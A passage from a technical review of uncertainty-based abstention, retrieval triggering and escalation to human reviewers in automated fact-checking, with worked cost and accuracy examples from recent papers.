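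The proof is short. The verdicts accepted at the looser threshold consist of those that pass the stricter one plus a middle band, so their error rate is a weighted average of the two groups' error rates. Say 60 verdicts pass the stricter threshold and 5% of them are wrong, while 20 more fall in the middle band and 20% of those are wrong. The looser threshold then accepts 80 verdicts, with a risk of

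(60/80) × 5% + (20/80) × 20% = 8.75%.

The band is at least as error-prone as the stricter group, so adding it can't lower the average error rate. This argument depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

A cost-based threshold does depend on the size of the confidences. Squaring every confidence in the ten-claim example, so that 90% becomes 81%, leaves their order and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. But the rule "accept anything above 85%" now accepts four verdicts instead of seven, and the expected cost rises from $580 to $760. The estimator that Yu and colleagues trained had this problem, ranking errors well but costing more to use.

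The right signal depends on what determines the number of checks. If an editor has time to check 30 claims in every 100, and mistakes in them would be about equally harmful, the editor can check the 30 with the lowest scores and ignore calibration. If the number of checks should depend on how harmful mistakes are, the scores have to be accurate probabilities, or someone has to correct them against past results. Later methods use past data to set a threshold with a proven limit on the error rate.

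Rank-calibration is a mild condition, but real signals violate it. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset. The best model was wrong on 44% of the questions when it answered all of them, and on 46% of those it answered at 80% coverage. All six did worse at 80% coverage than at full coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that abstention sharply reduces risk, although error rates did fall at lower coverage. On scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, risk fell from about 60% to 50%. That result is hard to rely on, because a version that skipped the evidence and defaulted to a noncommittal verdict scored 100%, apparently because every claim in that test had the same correct label.

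### Ninety-five claims and six deferrals

A fact-checking system can also decline to give a verdict without using a threshold. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) presents Evidence Chain Evaluation, an agent that can search the web and scholarly papers and run code. After up to eight rounds, it returns "confirmed," "refuted" or "uncertain" with a confidence score. The model itself decides when the evidence is too weak for a verdict, without using a formula.

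Yang tested it on 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, from eight areas including medicine, history and common misconceptions. The system deferred six and was right on 97.8% of the other 89. The same underlying model with ordinary web search answered all 95 and was right on 97.9%.

Evidence Chain Evaluation got 87 of 89 claims right and plain search got 93 of 95, so each made two errors. Deferring six claims therefore didn't reduce the number of errors. If a perfect human had then settled all six, the combined system would have tied with plain search but required six human checks. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that once a declined case goes to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what counts.

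Yang acknowledges most of this and reports that search was better on overall accuracy and on all three confidence measures. Overall accuracy and calibration error, one of the three, are a little unfair to the new system because they count every "uncertain" as a wrong answer. The case for Evidence Chain Evaluation is that it deferred where the evidence was weak. Five of the six deferred claims rested on web pages, news or forums, the lowest grade of outside evidence in its scheme. But so did most of the 95 claims, so this is weak support. The test also wasn't well suited to showing a benefit, because the model made only three errors without tools, which left a selective system very few to catch.

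Accuracy on answered claims means little on its own, since a checker could reach 100% by answering one easy question. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) makes the point that neither answered accuracy nor coverage, the share of claims answered, is sufficient by itself. A fair comparison would hold coverage equal, for example by letting plain search drop its six least confident verdicts. Reports should also include the exact prompt. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect made-up citations, changing the prompt's wording raised one model's rate of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

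### Doubt from an argument

All the signals so far reduce doubt to a number or leave it to the model's judgment. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) instead bases doubt on a structured argument between two models, a prover and a verifier. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five small claims, each of which someone could check separately. The verifier can accept the case, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must defend that claim or change its answer. If the verifier still hasn't accepted the case after 12 turns, the exchange ends in rejection. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

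The mask claim suggests how this could help with fact-checking. A prover arguing for "refuted" would have to defend a statement like "no group of wearers is at risk," which a second checker could challenge with the evidence about lung patients. The checker would have nothing as specific to challenge if it saw only a confidence score of 0.96.

Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, not news claims. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the verifier accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. A stricter verifier, told to challenge by default, accepted 65%, of which 89.9% were right. A pairing of two OpenAI models accepted 43%, of which 97.6% were right.

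Plain repetition, however, beat the strict dialogue on both coverage and precision. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, it was unanimous on 72% of them, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The dialogue uses fewer model calls per question, about three for the ordinary version and six for the strict one, against eight for repetition. But its coverage may be unstable, since a further run of the standard protocol accepted only 54.5% of answers, of which 93.5% were right.

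The better reason to use the dialogue is that it makes different mistakes from repeated sampling. Sampling was unanimous and wrong on 12 questions, and the strict dialogue rejected eight of those answers. It also rejected 27 unanimous answers that were right. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, but sampling can't find unanimous errors by itself. Both methods were confident on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

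The verifier has to be competent enough to ask a good question. On a much harder exam, answers that Haiku accepted were right less often than answers it did not accept. The method also assumes that the prover is defending its honest best answer, and the verifier judges the argument without looking anything up.

### Too little evidence or too much disagreement

A verifier's confidence can be low because there is little evidence either way or because the evidence conflicts. The checker that Abdaljalil and colleagues built breaks a claim into conditions and uses a small model to score how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each one. Confidence depends on the gap between the two scores. That gap is zero when both scores are 0.05, because the evidence barely supports or contradicts the condition, and also when both are 0.9, because the evidence strongly does both. Abdaljalil and colleagues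 acknowledge that their score can't distinguish these cases.

*InfoGatherer* (2026), which presents a system for gathering information before answering, measures conflict between sources separately from ignorance. It uses a branch of mathematics in which a source's belief can be divided among "supported," "refuted," and "either." Suppose one source puts 0.9 on "supported," another puts 0.9 on "refuted," and each puts the remaining 0.1 on "either." Multiplying these beliefs gives 0.09 for each verdict, 0.81 for conflict and 0.01 for ignorance. If each source instead puts 0.1 on its verdict and 0.9 on "either," each verdict still gets 0.09, but conflict is 0.01 and ignorance is 0.81. A pipeline that uses only the verdict scores would treat the two claims alike.

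When evidence is missing, the obvious next step is to look for more, and "not enough evidence" is a fair verdict only once the search is exhausted. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) describes a checker for short videos that adds pieces of evidence until they are sufficient and returns "insufficient" if it runs out of candidates. It recognized nearly twice as many of the insufficient cases as the same search did when forced to give a verdict. Such cases made up 59 of the 195 videos.

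When sources conflict, more searching may just add documents to both sides. Someone first has to establish that the conflict is real. The annotation rules in *EviBench* (2026), a test of product questions, count a conflict only when sources disagree about the same fact and nothing available resolves the disagreement. Figures from different dates don't qualify. When a conflict does qualify, the annotators record which two sources disagree, which is also what a human checker would want to see first.

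Many apparent conflicts in the evidence can be resolved without a human. The evidence-labelling instructions in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) rule out disagreement alone as a reason to abstain, and they distinguish between outdated information, conflicting research and misinformation. A newer figure replaces an outdated one, while a genuine dispute between studies may need a specialist or a verdict of "conflicting evidence." *CoVer* (2026) adds the case where the sources agree but the claim has several parts, such as a correct quotation attached to a false causal explanation. Giving each part its own verdict would often resolve this case.

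It is hard to get a cheap checker to distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting evidence" class. A pipeline that can't distinguish the two should probably run a search before sending the claim to a person. A search costs less, and it will either fill the gap or find the sources that disagree.

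## Searching for evidence first: retrieval triggered by uncertainty

A language model learns nothing after its training ends, and news claims are often about what happened last week. If a checker is unsure of such a claim, a second model may not help, because it probably lacks the same fact, but a search can supply it. Search makes a good first escalation because much doubt comes from missing information, which is cheap to look up. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) paid about a tenth of a cent per web search and put the total cost of checking a short claim at about two cents, while the human check in the first section's example costs $40. At two cents, the price hardly matters in the cost rule. If a wrong verdict costs $400, a two-cent check pays for itself by lowering the chance of error by just 0.005 percentage points.

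Better evidence can also improve accuracy more than a better model can. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave one model different evidence for the same 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model got 24 right with passages from a simple keyword search and 55 right with evidence that human annotators had collected. The gain on 55 climate claims was smaller, from 33 to 39. AVeriTeC's evidence consists of questions and answers that people wrote while checking the claim, so it is tidier than anything a real search would return.

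A model can be uncertain because it never learned a fact or because its training text offers several possible answers. In *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) illustrate the difference with two questions about football coaches. A model may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, an obscure club, so it needs to search. For Chelsea, its training text names several past coaches, so they would have the model reason longer about which is the most recent. They propose small classifiers to tell the two cases apart but have not yet tested them. Searching seems safer for the Chelsea question too, since the club may have changed coaches after the training data ended.

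### What sets off a search

Engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, when a system fetches documents and adds them to a model's prompt. The simplest version searches every time. Adaptive versions search only when some trigger suggests that the model needs help. Researchers built most triggers for answering questions, but a checker can easily turn a claim into a question. The best-known ones mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and newer papers use them mainly as baselines:

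- FLARE (2023) drafts the next sentence and looks at the probability of each token. If any is too low, it searches and then rewrites the sentence.
- Self-RAG (2024) trains the model to write special markers as it goes. One calls for a search, and others grade whether the passages are relevant and support the answer.
- Adaptive-RAG (2024) decides before answering. A classifier judges how complex the question is and chooses no search, one search or several.
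- DRAGIN (2024) combines the uncertainty of each token with the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the rest of the text depends on that token.
- SeaKR (2025) reads uncertainty from the model's internal states over repeated runs.

Apart from Adaptive-RAG, these methods all rely on the model's own signals, which may not reveal when the model is confidently wrong. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses training text instead. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question appear in a public training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, and searches for evidence if the average is below 1,000. After each drafted sentence, it extracts the pairs of names that the sentence connects. If a pair never appears within the same 1,000-token stretch of the corpus, it searches for evidence and has the model rewrite the sentence.

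In one of their examples, the model was asked about a film and wrongly named Mario Camerini as its director. DRAGIN measured little uncertainty in the name but a lot in "II," which came from the question, so any search would have started from the wrong word. QuCo-RAG found that the film and Camerini never appeared together in the corpus, which triggered a search for the film's director.

That result would probably reverse for the earlier claim that the drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12D. If the model gives G12D three times in ten, the end of that name has a probability of roughly 30%, and FLARE would search at any threshold above that. QuCo-RAG's second check probably wouldn't trigger a search, because articles about KRAS drugs are likely to mention sotorasib and G12D together. Min and colleagues acknowledge that two names can appear together without being related in the way the sentence claims.

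On questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, a 7-billion-parameter model using QuCo-RAG gave exactly the right answer 32.7% of the time. The best older trigger reached 25.3%, while searching once for every question reached 23.7% and not searching reached 20.1%. The name count alone reached 27.6% with an average of 0.76 searches per question, so it was more accurate than searching once for every question and used fewer searches. For the rarest names, FLARE and DRAGIN searched but did hardly better than no search.

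QuCo-RAG is less suited to breaking news. The names in a new story may never have appeared together in an older corpus, whether the story is true or false. The trigger would then fire on nearly every claim, which is the right response but hardly reduces the number of searches. It can also fire needlessly when the corpus uses another version of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City."

### Answer now or search again

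Xie and colleagues' FIRE system applies the idea to fact-checking. The model either labels a claim true or false, or writes a search query. If it searches, the system adds the results to the evidence and the model chooses again, until it answers or reaches a fixed limit. Models tended to repeat their queries even when told not to, so the system can also stop once consecutive queries or results are nearly identical.

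Compared with other fact-checking systems, FIRE cut the cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 on average and the cost of searches by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better accuracy. With a small OpenAI model, searches for one set of 631 claims cost $0.44, which at the stated price means about two searches for every three claims. Stopping when queries repeated lowered that to $0.29 without hurting accuracy. However, the system was too strict, and about two in five of the claims it called false were true. The savings were also measured with 2024 models on claims from chatbot answers. A model can judge many of those claims from memory, while claims that people send to fact-checkers are usually harder.

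*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested a similar agent on harder claims. The agent got 30 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims right, six more than a single search did, but only 31 of the 55 climate claims, two fewer than the single search. Part of the AVeriTeC gain may come from seeing more text, since the agent's second search returned eight passages and the single search only three. The more worrying result is that the agent seldom ran that second search. It ran one on 16 AVeriTeC claims and got 33 wrong, so at least 17 of its wrong verdicts were on claims where it had been confident enough to stop.

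A better trigger helps only if another search would find something and the model would use it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested both conditions on 293 claims with a 9-billion-parameter model. In the easy version of the test, the model searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence. One search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. With a single search, the system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model abstained on 15, and the system's validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

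One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict, an error that another search couldn't have fixed. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed "supported."

In the hard version, the model had to search some 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, large collections of archived web pages. Accuracy after one search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate methods recovered the loss. A larger model might search more skillfully, but with a small one, better sources and a better search index would probably help more than a cleverer rule for searching again.

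### Is a trigger better than always searching?

Two comparisons from 2026 reach rather different answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models to produce better triggers. One version states a confidence after answering. If it states confidence *p*, its reward is 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

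2*pq* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by saying 60% and only 0.20 by saying 100%, so bluffing doesn't pay.

The other version writes a marker mid-reasoning when it reaches an uncertain step. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. Apart from a small penalty for overuse, the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%.

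Guo and colleagues then compared these triggers with older ones on 500 questions from each of five datasets. With every method, the model answered once, searched if the trigger fired, and answered again.

| Method | Questions searched | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always search | 100% | 28.4% |
| FLARE | 99.0% | 20.8% |
| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
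| Trained confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |

The trained versions searched less and did much better, but better timing can't explain all of the improvement. On one dataset, never searching scored 29.2% and always searching scored 25.4%. Choosing perfectly between those two answers could have scored at most 54.6%, and only if the two methods never got the same question right. The version with trained confidence scored 52.4%, which suggests that the training also improved the answers themselves.

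Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested a method most organizations could use today, asking a commercial model how confident it is. In July 2026, they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 3,000 questions from six datasets. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence fell below a cutoff chosen on separate data, the system fetched up to five passages and asked again. The best cutoffs were 100% for the OpenAI and Google models and 90% for Anthropic's.

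They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how far their words overlapped with the correct answer. The confidence trigger averaged 0.483, always searching 0.467, and never searching 0.401. Searching the same number of questions chosen at random scored 0.459, so the stated confidence gave some information about where a search would help. But the trigger's advantage over always searching is doubtful. The trigger was significantly better in only two of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly worse in one. In one of the two where it was better, the OpenAI model searched on 98.8% of the questions. Skipping the other 1.2% could have raised the average by at most 0.012, but the measured gain was 0.034, so most of it must have come from something else, such as prompt wording or chance.

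The trigger also used 28.2% more tokens, even though it fetched 20.4% fewer passages, because asking for a first answer and a confidence estimate takes an extra model call. A fact-checker usually needs a source to cite anyway. The sensible default is therefore to search once for every claim that the pipeline doesn't match to an earlier check, and to use a trigger only to decide whether to search again.

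### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, which fact is missing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* illustrates this with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. If the first search shows that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, the missing fact is which country Alder is in, so the checker should search for that next instead of repeating the claim. Once it finds a page that places Alder in France, it can stop.

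Expected information gain measures how much reading a document should reduce the entropy of the possible verdicts on average. If "supported" and "refuted" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A source that points to the right verdict nine times in ten would shift the probabilities to 90% and 10% in one direction or the other, leaving 0.47 bits, so its expected gain is 0.53 bits. A source that would read the same whether the claim was true or false has an expected gain of zero, even if it looks relevant.

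In *Entropic Claim Resolution*, Di Gioia (2026) proposes stopping the search when entropy falls to a set level, such as 0.3 bits, and the evidence contains no open contradiction. With two possible verdicts, 0.3 bits means about 95% belief in one of them. In the example, one source isn't enough, but a second independent source that agrees lowers entropy to about 0.1 bits. If the search runs out of evidence first, the system reports the competing answers and their probabilities, which would be useful to an editor.

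Di Gioia's working version chooses evidence with a shortcut that is hard to defend. It scores each piece of evidence by how unequally it divides belief between the answers it supports and the rest. Evidence that supports every answer gets the highest score, although it can't distinguish between them, and evidence that divides belief evenly gets zero. Di Gioia says the method deliberately favors uneven splits to reach a conclusion quickly. The stopping rule doesn't depend on this shortcut and could work with a true estimate of information gain.

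Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, combines several stopping signals in one controller, which keeps a running summary of the evidence and updates it after every search. By default it works through these steps:

1. If the passages conflict or look unreliable, remove the bad ones, rewrite the query and search for replacements.
2. If the model has at least a 50% chance of answering correctly from what it has, answer.
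3. Otherwise, estimate the chance that one more search would make the question answerable. If it is at least 10%, search again, with a new query if the last search added little.
4. If it is lower, stop and give the best available answer, or abstain.

On 100 questions from each of six datasets, the controller scored 0.572 on the same kind of word-overlap scale and used 39% fewer tokens than a fixed schedule of repeated searches, which scored 0.555. The first step mattered most on questions that needed several facts, where accuracy fell from 68% to 63% when the controller removed weak passages without replacing them.

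A fact-checker would need different settings. Searching only when there is at least a 10% chance of success makes sense if a wrong answer costs about ten times as much as a search. If a search costs cents and a mistake costs $400, the controller would stop searching far too early, unless delay matters more than money. The 50% rule is also too loose for publication. Because it counts the model's memory as well as the retrieved evidence, the controller can stop with a correct answer and no source to cite. The controller's estimate of answerability also became noticeably less reliable when Pu moved it from Wikipedia text to web snippets, which are closer to what a fact-checker would find.

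### When the search makes a wrong answer look safe

The main criticism of searching first is that retrieved text can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked whether pregnant women can drink coffee. A search returns one document that says coffee is safe and another that warns against drinking too much, but the model relies on the first and confidently gives an incomplete answer.

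Their measurements are less alarming than the example. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions and counted how many options it had to keep to be about 90% sure of including the right one. On scientific claims, ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 70% and cut the average number of options from 2.59 to 1.94. On health claims, accuracy rose from 45% to 54%, but the number of options hardly changed. Adding ten irrelevant documents to each search sharply reduced accuracy on two of three datasets for most methods. A confidence gate can handle that, because the verdicts that got worse were also less certain.

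More evidence can lower accuracy. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) gave four models the text that fact-checkers had used and then added an image. Accuracy fell in all four, even when the image came from the fact-checkers' own evidence, and it fell further when the image came from a search.

Plausible but false text is more dangerous than irrelevant text. When Pu planted misleading passages, the controller adopted the false answer on 25% of questions, and simpler systems did so on 35% to 41%. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) studies agreement among repeated answers in such cases. One question asked which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search fixed on Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighboring temple. The model then answered "Ramesses II" all five times, so the semantic entropy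 was zero and a gate based on agreement would have accepted the answer.

Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. Sampling more answers doesn't change the documents the model has been given. Suppose a misleading set of documents leads the model to the same wrong answer 95% of the time (the numbers are invented). If every run uses those documents, all five answers will be wrong and identical 77% of the time. If each run searches separately and gets the misleading set only half the time, this falls to about 2%. Runs can also repeat the same wrong answer when a search finds nothing, because the model then relies on the same faulty memory each time.

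To see how common lock-in might be, Julka took five answers per question from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on six datasets. The five answers were unanimous in 59% of errors with ordinary retrieval and 42% with retrieval that follows links between named people, places and things. These figures are upper limits on lock-in, since a model can also repeat a mistake when its documents are good. Taking more answers helped little. On the Wikipedia-based dataset where ordinary retrieval did worst, the share of errors that were unanimous fell from 79% with five answers to 68% with 20.

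Two other signals can still reveal an error. One is whether the search found anything usable, which a pipeline can record without extra computation. In Julka's stress test, which removed the system's backup search methods, all 48 unanimous errors on clinical questions came from searches that had returned nothing usable. The other signal is whether the retrieved passages support the answer, which a separate model can judge by comparing the two. In the Osireion case, the passages contradicted the answer "Ramesses II," and this was the only check that flagged it.

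The second signal is weaker than its main result suggests. In the stress test, it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 72% of the time, while a measure of disagreement among answers did so only 23% of the time, far worse than guessing. But much of that success came from answers for which the search found nothing. These automatically received a middling risk score, higher than that of well-supported answers. When the search did find something, the support check was right only 56% of the time.

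Julka also tried accepting an answer only if the repeated answers agreed, the passages supported it, and the links between names led to it. Accepted answers were 91.9% accurate, compared with 69.7% for all answers. The rule accepted 7.7% of all answers, or about 86, of which seven were wrong. A newsroom that used this rule would have to send more than nine in ten claims to the next tier.

All three checks can pass if the retrieved page is wrong and the model's answer accurately reflects it. Searching again in different words for a second source that doesn't depend on the first gives better protection. Full Fact's researchers similarly aim for two sources on the central point. Two articles that copy the same press release count as one source, and a stopping rule that treats them as independent will end the search too soon.

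## Escalating only where the next checker does better

When a search fails to settle a claim, the usual next step is a stronger model or a person. That helps only if the new checker is more likely to get the claim right. Suppose a post claims that a minister threatened to resign at a private meeting. A model may be only 50% sure of its verdict, but a researcher who can't reach anyone who was in the room will hardly do better. A system that escalates the most uncertain claims first would put this one at the front of the queue, where it could use up a day of the researcher's time. The alternative is to rank claims by expected gain, which is how much the next check is expected to raise the chance of a correct verdict.

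### The rule for two checkers

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule for a pair of checkers is to escalate when

chance the second checker is right − chance the first checker is right > added cost of the second checker.

The cost of a check is expressed in units of accuracy. If a wrong verdict costs $400, a $40 check must raise accuracy by 10 percentage points to break even. This is the cost rule from the first section, except that the second checker's accuracy can now differ from claim to claim. The numbers below are invented.

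| Claim about | Model is right | Reviewer is right | Gain | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private meeting | 50% | 52% | 2 points | No |
| A crime statistic | 70% | 95% | 25 points | Yes |
| An engineering standard | 75% | 78% | 3 points | No |
| A quotation | 80% | 96% | 16 points | Yes |

An editor who has time for two reviews and chooses the claims the model is least sure of would review the private meeting and the crime statistic, for a total gain of 27 points. Reviewing the statistic and the quotation instead would gain 41 points. The model's verdict on the private meeting would still be no more reliable than a coin flip, but nobody has to publish it, and "not enough evidence" may well be the correct verdict.

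Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that escalating by the first checker's confidence alone selects the same claims as the best rule whenever sorting claims by confidence gives the same order as sorting them by the gain. The simplest case is when the second checker is equally accurate on every claim, because escalation then helps most on the claims with the lowest confidence. Chow's rule covers the special case where the second checker is never wrong.

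### Where confidence sends the wrong claims

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the two orders come apart, and tested each with image classifiers.

The second checker may be a specialist. In one experiment, a small general classifier was paired with a larger one trained on every dog picture in the dataset but only 4% or 2% of the other pictures. The confidence rule escalated every picture the small model was unsure of, including many that the dog specialist was even worse at classifying. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, taking its strengths into account improved results very little. A newsroom with one excellent health reporter is more like the dog specialist case, since a doubtful health claim is worth that reporter's time and a doubtful claim about football transfers probably isn't.

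Escalation may not help when labels are noisy. In another test, researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Neither model could do better than guess on those categories, but the confidence rule still escalated pictures from them because the small model's confidence was low. Escalation is probably also wasted on some claims that fact-checkers label inconsistently.

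The remaining situation is distribution shift, where new cases differ from the training data. Some categories had 500 training pictures and others only 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each. The larger model handled the rare categories better, so pictures from those categories were the ones to escalate, but the small model's confidence did not reliably identify them. A checker trained mostly on American politics might have the same trouble with a claim about a Kenyan election.

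### Training the rule on past verdicts

The best rule depends on the second checker's chance of being right, which must be estimated before the second check is run. To do this, Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on examples with known answers and score each example +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. They then train a small neural network to predict this score from the first model's output alone. In all three situations, rules based on these predictions beat confidence-based rules over much of the range of escalation rates. However, with a larger model whose training included 8% of the non-dog pictures, the larger model's advantage was harder to predict, and the network did poorly on new examples despite fitting its training examples well.

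Learning to defer means training a system to choose between its own answer and an expert's. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) describes a version for several experts. Each training record holds the input, the correct label and every expert's answer. The model has one output for each possible label and one for each expert. Training raises the output for the correct label, and raises an expert's output only when that expert answered correctly. On a new case, the system finds the highest output and either answers with that label or defers to that expert.

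These outputs also yield an estimate of each expert's accuracy, but in the standard version that estimate can exceed 100%. With one expert, it is *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of the total output that goes to deferring, so a *t* of 0.6 gives an estimated accuracy of 150%. With several experts, a mistake in one estimate can also spread to the others. Verma and colleagues propose a version that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each expert, which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%, though they found trade-offs between the two versions in practice.

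The bigger obstacle is data. The learning-to-defer systems used for comparison in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) needed 8,000 labels from each expert for a set of skin-lesion images and 50,000 for a set of everyday objects, and no newsroom has 8,000 claims that all its researchers have checked.

Bary and colleagues use only 840 and 1,500 labels per expert. Their system first lists the labels that the model rates as plausible. If only one is left, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it uses a small table of each expert's past answers to pick whoever has been best at telling those labels apart. In fact-checking, if "refuted" and "conflicting evidence" were both plausible, the system would send the claim to the researcher who most reliably distinguishes those two. The skin-lesion table needed only 140 answers per expert, and most of the remaining labels went to tuning.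 The method beat every learning-to-defer system on skin lesions with two of the three models tested. However, the lesion experts were simulated, and real reviewers may be less consistent.

### Checkers that miss the same claims

A learned rule can't create an advantage that the second checker doesn't have. Bouchard (2026) proves in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that the gain from escalating by a score rather than at random grows with how well the score separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, and shrinks with how well it separates the next model's. A score that mainly reflects a question's difficulty separates right from wrong answers for both models, so it will escalate many questions that the next model also gets wrong.

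Bouchard tested escalation between language models, using eight models and five sets of questions. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points on average. A third model did help on four of the five sets when simulated scores predicted the current model's errors very accurately. That benefit disappeared when equally accurate scores worked by detecting questions that were difficult across models.

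The experiment also tested the rule itself by training scores to predict the benefit of escalating. For two-model cascades, one such score gave the largest gain of all nine scores on three of the five question sets, beating the best untrained score by up to 0.7 points. On the other two, it lost to untrained scores by as much as 1.6 points. This kind of training will therefore probably bring at most a modest improvement to a pipeline that already has a decent confidence score.

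Different kinds of checker can still share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap classifier with three language models at grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On the classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Sending the classifier's doubtful grades to a language model therefore improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Some of the classifier's confident errors may be disputes about the labels, because human raters had disagreed on most of the items that several of them had rated.

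More escalation can make results worse. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the strongest of three judges went first and escalated its least confident verdicts. Accuracy on three types of error peaked when it escalated 20% to 30% of its verdicts. On another type, every escalation rate tested made the results worse.

### The break-even condition

Whether a batch of escalated claims is worth reviewing comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a model sends the 100 claims it is least sure of to a reviewer, and it would have been right on 70 of them. The other claims keep their verdicts, so only these 100 can change the total. If the reviewer is right on 80, escalation gains ten correct verdicts. If the reviewer is right on 60, it loses ten, and the publisher has paid for 100 reviews. In general,

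change in correct verdicts = number escalated × (reviewer's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them).

Escalation raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated claims. A reviewer's overall record can be misleading here, since someone who is right on 90% of ordinary claims may be right on far fewer of the hard ones. The reviewer must also prevent enough errors to cover the cost of review. If a review costs $40 and an error costs $400, 100 reviews cost $4,000 and must prevent a net ten errors to break even. If the model alone would get 70 of those 100 claims right, the reviewer needs to get 80 right.

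An average can hide claims that are well worth sending. Say half of the 100 are political and half are technical:

| Claims | Model is right on | Reviewer is right on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 political | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| 50 technical | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Escalating all 100 claims adds no correct verdicts overall, while escalating only the political ones adds 15 at half the cost. A confidence threshold can't separate the two topics if the model is equally unsure about both.

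### River temperatures and a 93% reviewer

Yu and colleagues tested the break-even condition on their forecasts of water too warm for salmon. Their model uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above 18°C, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. A second model estimated the risk that each forecast was wrong, using six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement between models and how unusual the day's readings were.

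The learned rule escalated 44% of days, and the forecasts for those days were already right 93.05% of the time. Because missing a warm day is such a serious error, the rule escalates many forecasts that are probably correct, so a reviewer must be right more than 93.05% of the time to raise overall accuracy. The simulations matched the formula. With reviewers who were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%, and with 95% reviewers it rose to 93.6%.

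When the rule allowed for their mistakes, reviewers who were right only 70% of the time cut the daily cost from about 2.6 review-units to 1.56, even though overall accuracy dropped to 84.2%. They caught some high-cost misses and added many low-cost false alarms. But Yu and colleagues saved nearly twice as much without any reviewers by having the model raise an alarm at a lower probability, which brought the daily cost down to 0.596. Before adding a second checker, it's worth checking whether the first one is using the wrong cutoff.

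As the first section noted, the learned model had a higher daily cost than Chow's rule (0.567 against 0.416), even though it ranked errors better (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 12 other forecasting models. Learned risk had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of them, but so did a simple recalibration of confidence using the same data, and the average costs of the two were too close to separate. Most of the learned model's benefit therefore probably came from better calibration.

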